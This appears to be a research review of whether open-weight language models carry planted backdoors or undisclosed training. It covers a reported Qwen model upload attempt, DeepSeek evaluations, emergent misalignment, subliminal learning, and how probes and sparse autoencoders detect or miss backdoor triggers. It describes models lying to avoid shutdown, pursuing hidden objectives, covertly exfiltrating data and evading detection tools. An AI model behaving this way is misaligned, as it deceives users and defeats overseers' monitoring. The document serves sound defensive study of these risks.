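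Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cornelißen adds, citing The Register, that the reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place, which makes the episode sound as much like confusion as concealment. The upload would have been harmless in itself, because the command contained only the test string, not the information the model had just looked up, as Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*.

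Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when the researchers ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. But Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent steps a week could still have up to 100 such calls in that time.

Because the event is so rare, Cohere tried to provoke it rather than wait for it. They gave the model part of its own recorded reasoning and the beginning of a command, then let it continue hundreds of times. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 23% to 36% of the continuations, the model tried to contact the address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. It also reports that when Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share with a host on Cohere's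 watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common such host was an Alibaba file service.

These percentages measure what the model does after a researcher has started a command for it, not how often it would start one itself. The jump to 92% is no surprise, because a command that saves a download needs an address to download from. The watchlist figure is more interesting, because it suggests that when a command needs an address, the model readily fills in one belonging to Alibaba's services.

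The security company Check Point examined the same recording three days later. Its *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes replaying the moment 64 times, each time giving the model everything up to the destination of the upload and having it fill in the rest. The model produced 52 different hosts, some of which were invalid or pointed back to the local network, according to Wes (2026) in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. No single host can therefore have appeared more than 13 times. If somebody had trained the model to send data to one collection point, that address should have come up far more often.

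Check Point also restarted the recording from an earlier point, where the model checks which transfer tools are available. Swapping the order of two tools in that check changed how often the model went on to use curl on the network. A deliberately built upload routine should not depend much on such a trivial detail. But as Check Point acknowledged, its replays also begin after the model has started to use a tool, so they have the same gap as Cohere's.

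Cohere named two possible causes, a leftover from training and a deliberate attempt to call home, and said it could not tell which was right. If Alibaba trained the model as an agent in test environments on its own cloud, the model would have seen many commands that save files to Alibaba storage and might occasionally repeat one out of place. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, wrote on X that a training artefact was the likely cause.

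Other critics thought the model was generating sample activity to test its detection rule. This explanation fits less well, because the rule was meant to catch a download followed by execution, but the model attempted an upload. Franzen also found that the storage location did not exist when VentureBeat looked, although it might have existed during the test.

The biggest gap in Cohere's evidence is that the company has not published results from the same test for Llama, DeepSeek, OpenAI's open-weight models or its own models. Perhaps American models occasionally try to upload test strings to Amazon's cloud and nobody has checked. To be 95% confident that another model does this less than once in 100,000 calls, a tester would need to run about 300,000 calls without a single case.

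Cohere also has a commercial interest in the result. It competes with Alibaba, sells models to governments, and used the same post to call for government rules on where models come from. It did release the recording and a script for the follow-up tests so that others could examine them. Check Point sells security products for AI agents, so it also benefits when companies worry about those agents, though its findings made the story less dramatic. Alibaba had not responded to press enquiries by 27 October, according to Cornelißen.

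### Do some customers get worse code?

A coding model could do harm without contacting any server if it wrote less secure code for particular customers. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested for something like this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, coding tasks that included irrelevant details about the customer. They ran the downloaded weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have affected the results.

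The share of the model's answers with serious security flaws rose from a baseline of 19% to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require public AI services to reflect "core socialist values", and a model trained to respond negatively to certain topics might also write less secure code when those topics come up. In earlier research, models fine-tuned on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaved badly in unrelated conversations. On this account, the weaker code was an accidental result of deliberate political training, but it would leave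 affected customers just as exposed as if someone had planned it.

A tester who tries many customer names will by chance find a few that get unusually bad code, even if the model treats everyone alike. The most extreme names need a second test on fresh tasks, and the comparison should include equally controversial names from other countries. The finding that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for some named customers needs the same checks before anyone attributes it to the names. Companies that sell security products also have a reason to publicise a frightening result, which makes it more important that outsiders can rerun the prompts.

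The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards), the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

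These differences are large, but weak safety training would explain them without any hidden behaviour. The evaluation measured how easily other people can misuse or hijack the models, not whether DeepSeek planted anything in them. CAISI also has an interest in the result, since it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes exports of American AI.

### What would show that somebody planted a behaviour?

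Evidence helps distinguish a planted behaviour from an accident only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. By that standard, the Beijing address is weak evidence. Alibaba might use its own cloud to collect stolen data, but a model that learned from Alibaba's systems would produce the same kind of address by accident. The mismatch between the model's reasoning and its actions is also weak evidence, since models often describe their own behaviour inaccurately.

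Cohere's rerun is more informative. If the prompt had contained a reliable trigger, running it again should have produced another upload. But a planted backdoor can be unreliable, particularly after further training, as Zhan and colleagues found with their credential-stealing backdoor. Even after that training, it worked far more often than once in 100,000 calls. However, their tests always included the trigger, and nobody knows whether any of Cohere's calls did. The varied destinations and the missing storage location also fit an accident better than a working scheme to collect data.

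The case that a behaviour was planted would be stronger if other teams could reproduce the trigger, and if the behaviour appeared reliably with the trigger but disappeared when someone changed the trigger slightly. The behaviour should also be useful to somebody, for example by sending data to a working address that the developer controls, and be absent from other models tested in the same way. Even this evidence would not prove that the behaviour was planted, because models can acquire trigger-like weaknesses, which researchers call natural trojans, through ordinary training. Nor would it show who was responsible, since a rogue employee or an outsider who poisoned web pages could leave the same behaviour in the weights.

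With the developer's intermediate checkpoints and training data, researchers could identify the stage at which the behaviour first appeared and search that stage's data for examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour. Finding such examples would establish how the model learned it. Showing that someone intended it would take evidence about people, such as a log of who added the examples, internal messages or testimony from staff. The model's behaviour can't establish intent in the contamination case either, because Qwen would complete MATH-500 questions equally well whether a web crawler had collected them by accident or an employee had added them to raise the score.

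There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a major developer planting a covert backdoor in a model it released. The closest example is political censorship in Chinese models, which is deliberate and depends on the topic, but it is widely known and required by law. The lack of a confirmed case is moderately reassuring about crude backdoors, because millions of people run these models and many security companies have reason to look for one. It is much less reassuring about backdoors with rare triggers, which could go unnoticed however many people use the model.

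## Which safety findings would hidden training invalidate?

A team can report that a model lied in a test while knowing very little about how the developer trained it, but needs to know a great deal about the training to report that a model is free of deception. How much a backdoor or undisclosed training undermines a finding depends on what the team claims, and most safety findings are one of four kinds of claim.

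| Claim | If the model has a backdoor that stays dormant during the study | If the model had undisclosed training |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: this behaviour can occur | Mostly holds | Holds for this model, but other models may differ |
| Effect: this intervention causes that change | Holds for prompts without the trigger | The change is real, but its size may depend on the hidden training |
| Origin: this behaviour arises without being taught | Mostly holds, since the backdoor did not produce what the team saw | Fails if the hidden data taught the behaviour |
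| Absence: this model lacks a certain behaviour | Fails | Unreliable if the developer trained on the test or something like it |

Suppose a team tests a model in 200 scenarios where lying would help it avoid being shut down, and it lies in 14. If the model has a backdoor but none of the scenarios contains the trigger, the backdoor did not cause those lies, and the finding is still valid. If one of the 14 happened to contain the trigger, the model still lied, but the team would be wrong to expect the same from a model without the backdoor.

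If a model lies in none of 1,000 test scenarios, that is good evidence that it lies less than about 0.3% of the time in scenarios of the same kind. But a model that lies only when it sees a rare phrase would also have passed the test.

In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) similarly separate evidence that a behaviour occurs, evidence that it has consequences outside the test, and evidence of why it happens. They complain that researchers often show only that a behaviour occurs but write as if they had shown its cause. Hidden training makes this problem worse, because claims about causes depend much more on the model's history than claims that a behaviour occurs.

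### When does a hidden flaw cancel out?

Claims about an intervention's effect seem fairly safe, because the two versions of the model being compared share any undisclosed training. Whether that training cancels out depends on how it affects the results. In an invented example, researchers fine-tune three models on the same narrow dataset and measure how often each gives harmful answers.

| Invented model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Increase |
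|---|---|---|---|
| No undisclosed training | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| Undisclosed training that adds 5 points to both arms | 6% | 9% | 3 points |
| Undisclosed training that makes the model more sensitive to fine-tuning | 1% | 21% | 20 points |

The harmful-answer rate can be written as

rate = a + bT + cH + dTH,

where T is 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 for a model with undisclosed training and 0 otherwise. Here a is the 1% starting rate and b is the 3 points that fine-tuning adds by itself. The hidden training adds c to both arms, and d only when combined with fine-tuning. In a model with undisclosed training, the increase is

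(a + b + c + d) − (a + c) = b + d.

Comparing the two arms cancels c, the flaw that affects both equally, but not d, the interaction. In the third model, c is 0 and d is 17, so most of the 20-point increase comes from something the researchers don't know about.

If researchers study only this model, they see the 20 points but can't divide them into 3 and 17, because they never observe a model with H = 0. More prompts or training runs would only make the 20-point estimate more precise. The 1% starting rate wouldn't alert them either, because the clean model starts at the same rate. Other models from the same family might not help, since they could share the undisclosed training. Even the cancelling flaw can mislead a team that reports ratios, because going from 1% to 4% is a fourfold increase and going from 6% to 9% is a 50% increase, although both are rises of 3 points.

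Testing a second family would show that the 20 points do not generalise, but not why, because model families also differ in size, architecture and disclosed training. To measure d, researchers need two models that differ only in the training they suspect. However, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most work on the circuits inside models examines one model, often at one checkpoint, although behaviours found in one model may be missing from another trained on slightly different data.

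The random rewards that improved Qwen2.5-Math but not Llama are a real example of an intervention whose effect depended on earlier training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a more controlled example, using artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version. The researchers varied the share of misaligned data in pretraining, trained every model on the aligned version, and then trained it on the misaligned version in one narrow area. On a hard task, more misaligned pretraining data made the bad behaviour spread further into other areas. The spread, relative to the change in the narrow area, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. This is an interaction of the kind in the example, but nobody has shown that it exists in models trained on ordinary language, or that it has the same size there.

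### Emergent misalignment across model families

Researchers have made all four kinds of claim about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

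*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Betley and colleagues saw the effect in several models, most strongly in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Both developers keep their training data private, so the original results could not show how much of the effect came from the insecure code and how much from something these models had learned earlier.

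Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested for it in 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on insecure code and separately on secure code, using two random seeds. Each resulting model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Only two models scored significantly worse with both seeds when trained on insecure code rather than secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 points lower with one seed and 4.4 with the other, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three models, including Llama-3.1-70B, had a significant gap with only one seed, and the other seven had no significant gap with either.

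Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect correlated with size across the 13 models (r = 0.67). Costa and Vicente (2026) also found in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four large models they tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the original study found a strong effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

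A broader comparison found no clear relationship with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, they calculated

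Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model always misbehaves after fine-tuning. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306, and the two Gemma 3 models about 0.22.

This range is far wider than the difference between 3 and 20 points in the invented example, but undisclosed training is only one possible reason for it. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8 may have barely changed because of how Domingues and colleagues trained it. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and in 48 of its 64 layers the added weights did not reach the part that carries information between tokens.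 Two older Qwen models scored 0.236 and 0.197, so it would be wrong to conclude that Qwen models in general are resistant. The team trained each combination only once, and they acknowledge that the models may have seen the test questions in pretraining.

Misalignment rates are also hard to compare between papers because they depend on how researchers measure them. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues rescored identical answers with different judge models and slightly different cut-offs, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular tastes in art, and classified 5.9% of the coherent answers as misaligned. A similar rate after training on harmful data would therefore be weak evidence that the harmful content caused the misalignment. Tests can also miss misalignment that training did cause. Domingues and colleagues found an average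 rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions after insecure-code training, but their more specific tests detected an increase in discrimination.

Emergent misalignment can occur without undisclosed training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, produced it in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a fully open model. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 4.48% of the model's answers were misaligned and coherent. Undisclosed training could still make other models more or less susceptible. The misalignment rate also depends on the fine-tuning data. It fell by 52.5% on average when the team rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same.

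A remedy that works after one kind of fine-tuning can backfire after another, even on the same starting model. Li, Dai and colleagues found a direction associated with misalignment in the medical-advice Olmo's internal activity. Removing it cut the model's misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%. When they instead removed from the medical model the corresponding direction found in an Olmo trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28%. Testing only the first combination would have given a correct result for that model but a poor general recommendation.

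Several teams have firmly established, in several model families, that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. Nobody has established a general rate, and the differences between families are too confounded with size, architecture and method to reveal anything about training that developers did not disclose.

### Did anyone teach the model to misbehave?

The insecure-code examples did not include praise for Nazis, so Betley and colleagues could say that their fine-tuning data had not taught the model to praise them. That data can't show whether the model had learned to do so earlier, so a claim about where the behavior came from also depends on the developer's account of the earlier training.

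Emergent misalignment does not seem to require a company's undisclosed assistant training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, found it in models that had received no safety training. That leaves pretraining, which exposes every large model to text about villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that fine-tuning on misaligned data had strengthened in four open-weight models. Artificially strengthening single features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text linked to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

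Such stories could plausibly have supplied the behaviour, but the search does not prove that they did, because a feature for villainy would respond to villain stories whichever documents had created it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen models before assistant training with fine-tuned, misaligned versions. On two larger sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of the pretrained and misaligned models had an average correlation of about 0.3. Questions on which the pretrained model scored low therefore had a weak tendency to produce low scores after fine-tuning.

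The direct way to test how pretraining text influences a model is to change the text and train the model again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, which took roughly 20,000 H100-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. They trained one model on ordinary web data and another on the same data with most text about AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about AI systems to the ordinary data, at about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

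The team then told the models they were AI assistants and gave them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in the main set of questions. The team kept a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, out of the documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

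| Text about AI in pretraining | Main questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect on the model, and its answers to the textbook questions show that it had not just memorised the right choices. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not carry over to the textbook questions. The filtering result is harder to interpret, because filtering removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and the model may simply have known less about the situations in the questions.

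Some of the difference survived post-training. All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When they were then instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary data made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose training data included text about aligned AI. The model whose data included text about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to such text may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target.

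Even a short undisclosed stage could have this kind of influence. In one version of the experiment, the team added the documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for a model that had received the documents throughout. A developer could add such a stage and leave it out of the report, and a researcher might then credit the model's good behaviour to its safety training.

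These results come from one small model size, one training run per condition, and two-option questions, so they provide little evidence about what a capable agent would do. They also don't explain why some model families are more prone to emergent misalignment. Training on text about well-behaved AI did not protect the models when the team fine-tuned them on narrowly harmful data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

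A search of the training data can reveal villain stories, but some influences may leave nothing recognisable to search for. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. When asked, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

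The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model and so had the same starting weights. One proposed explanation is that a model's outputs are entangled, so making one token more probable also makes certain unrelated tokens more probable. If the teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it produces, a student with the same entanglements may develop a stronger preference for cats as it learns to copy those numbers. A student with different starting weights would have different entanglements.

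Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models but not in Llama 3.1. It was strongest when the LoRA add-on was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%, when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

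The word "artifact" in the title may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. Still, the results make it unlikely that subliminal learning is a major way for traits to pass between companies' models. If a developer secretly pretrains a new model on a rival model's outputs, the two models have different starting weights, and the new one will learn far more from the text's plain content, such as the rival model's opinions, writing style and refusals. A researcher who finds that two companies' models refuse in similar ways might therefore think the similarity arose naturally when it was copied.

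Subliminal transfer is more plausible within a model family. A developer might use one version of a model to generate training data for another, or a researcher might fine-tune Qwen on data from somebody else's modified Qwen. Inspecting the data would not rule out a transferred trait, but researchers can exclude this possibility by using text written by people. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most upvoted and most downvoted answers both caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. Emergent misalignment therefore does not depend on hidden signals from another model.

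### A clean test result without a clean model

A finding that a model lacks some behavior can be wrong even when nobody has planted a backdoor. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and normal assistant answers. On the original eight questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding examples, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%.

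The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for fish dishes that contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. This is close to how undisclosed training would look in practice, since a developer who accidentally includes harmful examples will almost always mix them with much more ordinary data.

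Further training on good behaviour did not reliably remove the misbehaviour. Models first trained on insecure code still misbehaved in response to coding cues after training on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. Stopping the harmful training early was not fully reliable either. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping in time avoided the misalignment on their benchmark. But under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B misbehaved much like the fully trained one.

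Dubiński and colleagues also overturned a published finding of no emergent misalignment. The original study had found none in control models trained on data in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. When the new team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data and mentioned an educational purpose in the test questions, misalignment appeared. They knew what to mention because they had the training data.

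## Would interpretability tools reveal a backdoor nobody is looking for?

Dubiński and colleagues knew which cue to add because they had the training data. A researcher with only the weights lacks that information but can examine the model's internal activity. If a backdoor leaves a trace there, an interpretability tool might detect it without anyone guessing the trigger. So far, these tools work well when researchers already know the trigger and much less well otherwise, largely because of how researchers build them.

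### How a probe and an SAE work

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the list typically has about 4,000 numbers. A linear probe reads one property from it. A simple way to build one is to collect activations for two labelled groups of inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests, and average each group. If the averages are μ₁ and μ₀, the probe's score for a new input with activations x is

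score = (μ₁ − μ₀) · x,

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The probe assigns any input that scores above a chosen threshold to the first group.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so a typical harmful request scores 6 and a typical harmless one scores 2. If a backdoor's trigger changed the activations to (1, 5), the score would still be 2. Even a large change in the second number doesn't affect the probe's score, because that number's average was the same for both groups.

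A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It converts x into a much longer list of feature strengths h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that the SAE learns in training, and b is a constant. Training favours an accurate copy made from few active features. The features have no names, so researchers work out what each one means from the text that activates it most.

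Both tools therefore depend on the inputs researchers give them. A feature for a trigger makes the copy more accurate only on text that contains the trigger, so without such text, training does not favor learning that feature. If the SAE learned it anyway, the researcher would have to pick it out from tens of thousands of others without ever seeing it respond to the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (2025), which proposes a way to inspect models without data, argues that no substitute dataset, however large and diverse, can effectively capture unknown backdoors.

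### Tests on planted backdoors

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI on detecting backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a test of each tool.

The SAE test compared two small RoBERTa models that answer questions about a passage: a clean one and one that gave the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. The team trained an SAE with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers, then recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as years and city names, in Wikipedia passages. Some passages contained "playfully", some contained "talkative" as a control, and the rest were random.

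If an SAE had learned a feature for the backdoor, the trigger should have changed the set of active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. The team measured the overlap between two sets as the number of features in both divided by the number in either. In several layers, the trigger reduced the overlap more in the poisoned model, but so did harmless differences between passages. The team knew the trigger and had chosen passages that contained it, but still could not conclude that the SAEs had learned anything about the backdoor.

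This is only weak evidence against SAEs. The test covered one poisoned model, and its measure was insensitive to small changes. If a passage activates 100 features and the trigger adds one more, the overlap falls only from 1 to 0.99, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

The probes did much better. The team built a probe for every backdoor at every layer of 40 language models that had learned to produce a fixed phrase after a fixed trigger. The positive examples were questions cut off right after the trigger. For one set of negative examples, the team ended the text with only the last word of the trigger, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising that word.

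They scored each probe by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the probe ranks every positive example above every negative one. The best probe for each backdoor averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly optimistic because the team picked the best layer by its score on the test data.

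The average combines two distinct groups. The best probes averaged 0.998 when the poisoned training data had put the planted phrase immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the phrase could come anywhere later in the text. One plausible reason is that the probe reads the activations at the end of the trigger, and the model need not be preparing the phrase by then unless it has to produce it next. The labels may also have contributed, since a triggered input counted as negative if the phrase did not appear within 50 tokens.

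When triggers are rare, a probe with an excellent ROC-AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, a probe that flags 99% of those inputs and 1% of all others would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every correct one.

The more basic limitation is that the team trained the probes on examples of the trigger. The results show that a backdoor can leave a clear signal in a model's activations, often by the fourth layer, but they don't show that anyone could find the signal without knowing the trigger.

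### A probe that does not need the trigger

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) suggested a way to detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger or what it makes the model do. The researchers built probes for models from the *Sleeper Agents* work, using generic questions that didn't refer to the trigger or the planted behaviour. One such question was whether the model was doing something dangerous. They paired each question with the answers "yes" and "no", subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other, and used the difference as the probe's direction. The probes distinguished prompts on which the models would misbehave from other prompts with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

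That remains one of the most encouraging results for someone facing an unknown backdoor. But the probe responds only when a prompt triggers the backdoor, so a company could use it to monitor a model in use, but it wouldn't help a researcher whose test prompts never include the trigger. Anthropic also planted the backdoors itself, and cautioned that models that become deceptive in some other way might not produce the same signal. There is also no obvious reason why a probe for danger should respond to a backdoor whose effect looks harmless, such as recommending one company's products.

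In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested in *Ghost Hunt* whether the same direction could switch a backdoor off. They were thinking of "abliterated" models, open-weight models that somebody has altered to stop them refusing requests. Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with that word in the name, mostly uploaded by individuals. Some have millions of downloads, and some researchers use them for safety work. Whoever removed the refusals could also have added a backdoor.

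The team tested steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The direction built from Anthropic's six questions did no better than random ones, and none of the adjustments disabled the backdoor in every model of a family while leaving the models usable. Steering worked better with a direction derived from the trigger, but a user would not know the trigger. Multiple-choice benchmarks could also miss the damage that steering did to a model's written answers, so a user might think a broken model was fine.

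This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because a direction can be good for detecting a behaviour and useless for stopping it.

### Why a good detector can be useless for control

The clearest evidence for that distinction comes from *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the French research institute Inria. It studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. When an English prompt ends with one sequence of three Latin-sounding words, the model continues in French. Another sequence makes it continue in German.

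The team trained SAEs on the models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, then looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or samples of pretraining text. They rated each feature by its F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the feature's activations that came from triggered prompts and R is the share of triggered prompts that activated it. A perfect detector scores 1.

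To test whether a feature also controlled the behaviour, they removed it from triggered prompts and checked whether the model stayed in English. They also added it to prompts without the trigger and checked whether the model switched language. The tests are separate because a feature might be necessary for the switch without being enough to cause it.

In the larger model, one feature from an attention component, which moves information between tokens, detected the French trigger perfectly (F1 of 1.0). But adding this feature made only 1% of ordinary prompts continue in French, and removing the selected features from that component did not reduce how often triggered prompts did so. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output, detected the trigger equally well and had much more effect on the output language. In the strongest case, removing them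 cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them made 89% of ordinary prompts continue in French.

German was harder to induce. Removing residual-stream features cut the German rate from 92% to zero, but adding a single feature never produced German more than 1% of the time at any layer tested. This may be because German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data.

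An attention feature of this kind activates reliably when the backdoor is triggered, but deleting the feature doesn't disable the backdoor. A safety team that deleted the feature and no longer saw the warning signal could wrongly conclude that it had removed the backdoor.

The study also tested how the share of triggered examples in an SAE's training data affects detection. At one late layer of the larger model, raising that share from about 0.02% to 1% lifted the best French detector's F1 from 0.30 to 0.87. At a middle layer, 0.02% was enough for an F1 of 0.95.

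Antoun and colleagues then trained SAEs on data without any triggers, as someone inspecting a suspicious model they had downloaded would have to. At the middle layer, the best features still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with 0.91. These scores are higher than the SAEs' dependence on training data would suggest, but they would make sense if the backdoor reuses the model's ordinary mechanisms for writing French and German. However, the team identified these features by running triggered prompts, which someone who did not know the trigger could not do.

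Some of these SAEs also lost most of the connection between the trigger and the switch in language, though they had learned to represent both French and German. When the team replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from the SAEs that gave the best steering, triggered prompts continued in French only 16% of the time and never in German. Anyone studying the model through those reconstructions would have seen little of the backdoor.

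Steering can work when researchers know which backdoor they are trying to remove. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues used it on models fine-tuned on a known backdoor dataset and made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe. That may be useful after somebody has found a backdoor, but about 20% of the responses stayed unsafe, which is a concern for anyone relying on steering for security.

### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

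Unlike these experiments, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) asked people to search a model without telling them what was wrong with it. One group trained a model to exploit known errors in the reward models that score answers during training, and not to admit this objective. Four other teams then tried to work out what was wrong.

Three teams could examine the weights and search the training data, and all three found the objective. They combined conversations with the model, SAE features and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find the objective.

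A researcher with an open-weight model is between these two positions, because they have the weights but not the data. The game does not show how well they would do, because the losing team had neither. The hidden objective also affected the model's answers to many ordinary requests, whereas a backdoor with a rare trigger would affect almost none.

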